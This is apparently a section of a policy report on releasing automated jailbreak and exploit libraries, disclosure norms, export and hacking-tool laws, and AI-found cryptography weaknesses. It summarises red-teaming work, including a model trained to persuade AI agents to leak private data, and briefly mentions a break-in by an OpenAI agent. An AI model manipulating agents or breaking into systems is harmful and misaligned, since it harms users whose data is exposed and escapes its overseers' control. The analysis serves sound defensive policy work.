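Jailbreak templates are probably easier to rebuild than these tools, because most templates need no training data. Since Jailbreak Foundry could work from papers alone, keeping a jailbreak's code private gives little protection once the paper is out. For software flaws, CVE-Genie's tests suggest that a description is often enough to rebuild an exploit in easy cases.

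The biological test is less informative about what a system learns from its own attacks, such as MemoAttack's memory. Like the training data, this material isn't in the paper. An attacker would have to attack a hosted model many times to build a similar memory for it, and the provider might notice. Withholding the memory could therefore work better than withholding the code.

#### Removing attack material from training

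Developers can also try to keep attack knowledge out of a model, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the change amid growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot expanded its training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

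Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to write a working exploit. The scores below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column is an inference from those scores.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
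|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Even this small effect is uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the drop may be only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The test could also have had 42 or 63 tasks, but 21 is the simplest explanation.

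Moonshot's result doesn't show that removing knowledge always fails. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept much of what Kimi K3 had learned about security. Removing material before the original training can work better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested language models trained without certain material related to biological threats, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of extra training.

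Results for specialised protein models are less reassuring. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but the effect didn't necessarily survive further training. The study behind it, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), measured how much computing it takes to restore the ability.

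Filtering is probably harder for hacking than for biology because a model can work out many exploits using general programming skills, which developers want it to keep.

Moonshot's test is mainly further evidence that a strong model may not need an attack library, at least for software exploits. The test didn't cover jailbreaks. Publishing a library could still be harmful, because an agent could use it to look up what its model didn't learn in training, which would be much easier than retraining the model.

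Moonshot itself supports openness. According to Maier, it argues that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually. Constantin reports that the company removed the material so that its open release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. By that standard, even a small reduction can matter. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's open model but would have scored higher without the removal. If the test had 21 tasks, the difference from DeepSeek's score is a single task in each case. A developer could apply the same standard to an attack library by comparing it with the best one that anyone can already download.

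## Release practice and the rules that apply

Developers of these systems generally agree that releasing them requires care, but few explain what that involves. Some release the whole system and others only part of it. They have a lot of freedom because most existing rules deal with single software flaws, AI models or exports.

### What developers recommend and what they release

Fang and colleagues end their warning about the misuse of Jailbreak Foundry by calling for responsible release practices, but they don't specify any. They made their code public, which may be reasonable since every attack they converted was already in a paper, but they don't explain that choice in their impact statement.

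Wu and colleagues repeat the call in Paper2Skill almost word for word, but make it more concrete. They want developers to define the scope of authorised testing, review the risks of anything they propose to release, and use that review to decide what to publish and under what access conditions. A developer could then release parts of one library on different terms, for example by giving everyone a faithful copy of an old jailbreak but limiting a new and stronger attack to vetted testers.

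Paper2Skill would be difficult to review this way because its appendices include versions of the instructions that tell a language model how to extract an attack from a paper. These instructions are part of the converter, which is harder to review than a finished package.

The *Claudini* team released every attack its agents discovered, along with the evaluation code. The team argues in the paper that the attacks are not a large jump in strength and that they need full access to the target model's internals. It adds that the weaknesses exist whether or not the attacks are published, so secrecy would only help attackers who find them on their own.

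The point about internals is reassuring for closed models but much less reassuring for open ones, whose internals anyone can download. The claim about strength is also hard to reconcile with the paper's results, because the new methods did far better than the best earlier method against an open safety filter.

Nellessen and Kachman (2026) chose a partial release for *David vs. Goliath*. They trained a small open model to talk AI agents into using their tools in ways they should refuse, such as passing on private data. On difficult tasks it hadn't seen, the model succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% before training. They planned to contact the companies whose models they had attacked and then release the code, the trained model and the test tasks. They publish full transcripts only for attacks on open models and withhold transcripts of successful attacks on commercial systems.

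Withholding the transcripts probably doesn't protect much, because anyone who downloads the trained model can use it to write new attacks. The trained model succeeded in 56.0% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model. Even the untrained model succeeded in 40.7% when given a plain description of the goal. Contacting the companies before release probably does more good, since it gives them time to respond.

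According to Happe and colleagues, researchers who build testing agents for ordinary software often offer a different reassurance, that their prototypes don't yet work well enough for real attacks. Even when this is true at publication, it may stop being true as soon as a user installs a stronger model. Happe and colleagues want researchers to publish a safety review with each tool that covers what the tool should refuse to do, what it can't reliably refuse, and what could happen if somebody modifies it.

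### The options and their costs

| Option | What other people get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything at once | Attackers get the same tool as defenders, and the developer can't take it back |
| Delayed release | Everything after a waiting period | Defenders have to wait too |
| Partial release | Some components or examples | Other researchers can't check everything, and attackers may be able to rebuild the rest |
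| Managed access | Use of the tool after vetting or under conditions | Vetting takes work and shuts out some legitimate users |
| No release | At most a description or a warning | Defenders can't run the tests, and nobody can verify the results |

Delaying a release is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to fix the flaws that the attacks exploit. Withholding part of a system makes the most sense when that part is hard to rebuild, which may be true of the system's memory of its own attacks.

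Another form of partial release is a small sample. Lempinen and colleagues based their 25-case test on a published attack with 560 variants, because running hundreds of similar tests is often impractical. Their choice suggests that defenders can check for a weakness without the full set. But a sample does little to stop attackers from using the same method, since one working template may be all they need.

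Managed access is harder to enforce for a jailbreak library than for an AI model. A company can offer a model online without releasing its weights. The owner of a library could run tests for customers without handing over the files, but the prompts would still have to reach the customer's model, and the customer could record them. The owner would therefore have to rely on contracts and choosing customers carefully.

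An open release cannot be undone, so it makes sense to start with a narrower one when the risk is uncertain, provided that somebody reviews the decision later. Without that review, a temporary restriction could become permanent by default.

### Why coordinated disclosure fits libraries poorly

Coordinated disclosure is the best-established norm for software flaws. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles reports of flaws, normally publishes details of a flaw 45 days after first telling the maker. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, gives makers 90 days to release a fix and, if they meet that deadline, usually waits another 30 days so users can install it. The deadline matters because it stops a maker from ignoring a report indefinitely.

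This works well for one flaw in one product whose maker can fix it. A library of jailbreaks may contain many attacks that work on many models and have no complete fix.

Jailbreak Foundry pairs 30 attacks with ten models, which makes 300 combinations. Of the attacks, 24 worked at least some of the time on GPT-5.1 and 15 did on GPT-OSS-120B, which makes 39 weaknesses to report for just two models. Notifying the companies would be fairly easy, since only four companies made all ten models. Deciding when to publish would be much harder, because a company might block one attack quickly and make little progress on another. Four of the ten models also have public weights, so no fix could reach every copy of them.

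The problem gets worse as a library grows. Suppose a developer adds one attack a week and keeps each one secret for 90 days. The number of attacks under embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before publication, would settle at about

90 ÷ 7 ≈ 13

The public version would always be three months out of date, which removes much of the benefit of fast automatic conversion. Each new AI model would also need testing against the whole library, and any successful attacks could lead to another round of reports.

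When an attack is converted from a published paper, there is often little left to keep secret except how well it works on current models. Coordinated disclosure makes more sense for attacks that agents discover or derive themselves. Happe and colleagues argue that researchers have the same duties to a system's maker whether a person or an agent found the flaw. But there seems to be no widely accepted waiting period before publishing a jailbreak that nobody can completely fix.

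### Shorter embargoes in open-source projects

Open-source projects are reconsidering embargoes even for ordinary flaws, because an agent can now sometimes write an exploit from little more than a rumour. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Madhavapeddy's case for faster patching and releases. A reader's comment on Schneier's post lists some of Madhavapeddy's proposals, including private development, continuous shipping and virtual patching.

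Private development would keep work on a fix out of public view, so that attackers who watch public code couldn't learn from it. But it would also exclude volunteers who might have spotted a mistake in the fix. Continuous shipping shortens the patch gap by releasing updates as soon as they are ready. It helps only if people install the updates quickly, and many organisations are reluctant to do that without testing them first.

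Virtual patching blocks an attack before it reaches the flawed program. A company that carries traffic for many websites can reject requests that match a known attack while the sites' owners install the real fix. This suits web software much better than programs on people's own computers. Providers of hosted AI models do something similar when they filter out a known jailbreak, although for them the filter may be the only fix.

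These measures would shorten the time a report has to stay secret, though private reports would still be necessary. Shortening that time is useful if secrets now leak faster or do more damage when they leak.

In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of publicly naming the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. This gives companies that build on the product time to prepare for a fix. But if agents need only a vague hint to find a flaw, the product's name may sometimes help attackers too, especially when the product is small.

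### Conferences and code-hosting sites

Conferences can influence what researchers release because researchers want their papers accepted. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, has told authors that 45 to 90 days' notice before publication is consistent with their ethical obligations. That guidance is less useful for a jailbreak that still works after the notice period than for a flaw that can be fixed within it.

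USENIX Security, another leading conference, has required authors since 2025 to discuss the ethics of their work. It also expects them to share their code and data by default and to justify any exceptions. These requirements can conflict for an attack library, since authors must either justify publishing everything on ethical grounds or explain why other researchers can't check what they withhold.

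Machine-learning conferences ask for less detail about release. ICML requires an impact statement, but its template has offered a stock sentence for authors who see nothing they need to highlight. Jailbreak Foundry called for responsible practices without specifying any, and ICML still accepted it for an oral presentation. The checklist for NeurIPS, another large conference, has asked whether authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer no if they justify it, and it isn't obvious that a library of attack code counts as data or a model.

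Happe and colleagues want conferences to require a structured assessment of dual use. Authors would have to compare the benefits for defenders and attackers, describe their safeguards, and say how easily people could deploy the tool and whether its release is reversible. This would at least make authors explain their choice. But reviewers would often have to judge the answers without good evidence of uplift, and the assessment might come too late, because authors often post papers, and sometimes code, months before a conference. Jailbreak Foundry's paper was public in February 2026, well before that year's ICML.

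Code-hosting sites have more direct control because they can remove files. GitHub revised its rules in June 2021, after the dispute over the Microsoft Exchange proof of concept. It explicitly permits dual-use security research, including exploits, but prohibits using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. It can also temporarily restrict access to a file that attackers are delivering through GitHub in an ongoing campaign.

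GitHub's rules would normally allow an attack library for research. GitHub doesn't assess each tool before someone uploads it, and its exception for ongoing attacks mainly covers attacks that use the site itself. A converter that people download and run elsewhere could cause harm without triggering that exception.

### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies already use managed access for some of their models' security capabilities. Under managed access, users reach a model through an interface where the company can monitor, log and restrict what they do. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but would at first limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Anthropic had limited public access to its Mythos Preview model earlier in the year. Happe and colleagues recommend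 managed access for models with offensive capabilities, along with thorough checks of customers' identities.

Such programmes can exclude people with a good reason to join. According to the comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy asked for help from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software, and said that small open-source projects lacked access to the most capable models. Governments can also influence who gets in. Happe and colleagues report that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos.

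Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agent, it first tried Anthropic's Opus model, but the model's cyber safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open model instead. An access programme therefore needs a quick way to approve defenders in an emergency.

These programmes control access to models. They don't directly cover attack libraries, but they could limit how people build them. Jailbreak Foundry's planner, coder and auditor ran on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company could have refused the work or restricted it to approved researchers. Developers of Metasploit modules never depended on outside companies in this way. This control weakens as open models improve, because developers can switch to models that no company supervises.

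### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls on tools that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and on some technology for developing it, but not on the intrusion software itself. Intrusion software gets around a device's protections to extract data or run an outsider's instructions. EU Regulation 2021/821 puts these controls into EU law.

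Security researchers objected that the controls would hinder ordinary work, such as reporting flaws across borders and taking part in international bug bounty programmes. According to Happe and colleagues, the United States declined to adopt the original wording, and the members later narrowed it. Since 2017 the controls on technology have exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Happe and colleagues conclude that any future export regime should define the controlled items narrowly, exempt research explicitly and involve security researchers in the drafting.

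An agent that writes software exploits could plausibly count as a tool for generating intrusion software. Most jailbreak templates fit the definition of intrusion software poorly, because they produce text for a model to answer and don't change how a program runs on a device. An attack that gets an AI agent to run commands is harder to classify.

Even when a tool fits the definition, the Wassenaar and EU lists exempt it if it is in the public domain, meaning that anyone can pass it on without restriction. A developer may therefore need a licence to share a tool privately with a few vetted partners abroad, but not to put it online for everyone. This could make the more cautious option harder, although the 2017 exemptions would cover some private exchanges.

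China also restricts exports of some AI technologies. In 2020, for example, it added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports.

China's rules could matter for attack libraries because Chinese institutions are prominent in the field. Wu and colleagues are mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and some of the Jailbreak Foundry team work in Shanghai and Beijing. A list of particular technologies wouldn't obviously cover a converter or the attacks it produces, but the government could add them later.

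### Laws against supplying hacking tools

Many countries also prohibit supplying tools for computer crime, but the supplier's purpose usually matters. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, calls on its members to criminalise distributing programs designed mainly for certain computer crimes when the supplier intends them for that use. It excludes tools for authorised testing or protecting a system.

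British law is stricter in one respect. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to supply a tool that one believes is likely to be used for such crimes, even if one doesn't want that to happen. The warnings in these papers acknowledge only that misuse is possible, which is different from believing that it is likely. This difference matters to authors who might worry that a warning in their own paper could count against them.

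Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Security professionals feared that it would make their ordinary tools illegal. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted it narrowly, holding that a program's suitability for crime isn't enough. The developer of a dual-use testing library would therefore have a good defence, but someone who built and advertised a tool for break-ins would not.

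Such laws apply more easily to software exploits than to jailbreaks because they depend on an underlying crime, such as unauthorised access to a computer. Someone who gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot through their own account has probably broken the provider's terms, but it is unclear whether they have gained unauthorised access. Getting an AI agent to reveal another person's private data would be much closer to a conventional computer crime. Nellessen and Kachman's model tried to do this, but only in simulations.

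Responsibility is also harder to assign when a tool changes after release. Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who builds good safeguards into a testing agent, and a user who later installs a stronger model that gets around them. They think it would be hard to blame the developer morally if nobody could have foreseen this. That defence is less convincing now than it was a few years ago, because developers know that new models can make the same agent far more capable.

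The EU's AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Happe and colleagues warn that releasing an attack tool as open source might count as putting it into service, which could bring it under the Act if it also qualified as high-risk. The Act's high-risk categories mostly cover uses such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, so a research jailbreak library wouldn't obviously fall into any of them.

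### What falls between the rules

None of these laws or policies seems to deal specifically with libraries that agents build from papers. The most important gap is that no rule clearly requires anyone to review the attacks an agent adds after release. A conference may review the original paper, and a developer may check the first version of the library, but the person running the agent might not even know what it has added since.

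Test results are another gap in the rules. A table of success rates can help an attacker choose what to try, even though it contains no exploit or new method. Coordinated disclosure is a partial precedent, since a developer could show each company its own results before publishing them. But fixing the weaknesses might take much longer than any normal embargo.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

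Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar decision about unpublished findings, with much more at stake. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

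The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and did not name the affected algorithms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods either. Withholding these details makes sense if agents can work from small hints, although other researchers can learn from even a general announcement that there is something to find.

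Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One substantially weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The two decisions are compatible if the main test is whether people currently depend on what the attack would break.

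The secrecy also gives people time to move to post-quantum cryptography, whereas users of a jailbroken model have no comparable replacement to move to. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

A drawback of this arrangement is that outside experts can't verify how serious the weaknesses are, and official accounts have been hard to reconcile. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint statement it issued with two other agencies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be right if the danger is serious but not immediate.

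Besides giving advice on disclosure, the government asked the companies to pause this line of research, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all of them did, and compares the wider arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Private consultation can be quick and can keep dangerous details out of public view, but outsiders cannot challenge a decision to withhold too much or too little.

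Most developers of attack libraries couldn't copy this approach. Anthropic and OpenAI controlled unpublished findings and had direct contact with the government. A university team that converts papers starts with material anyone can read and may have no similar contact. The precedent is more relevant to a developer whose agent discovers a serious new attack. That developer could keep the attack out of the public library, tell the affected companies and publish the rest.
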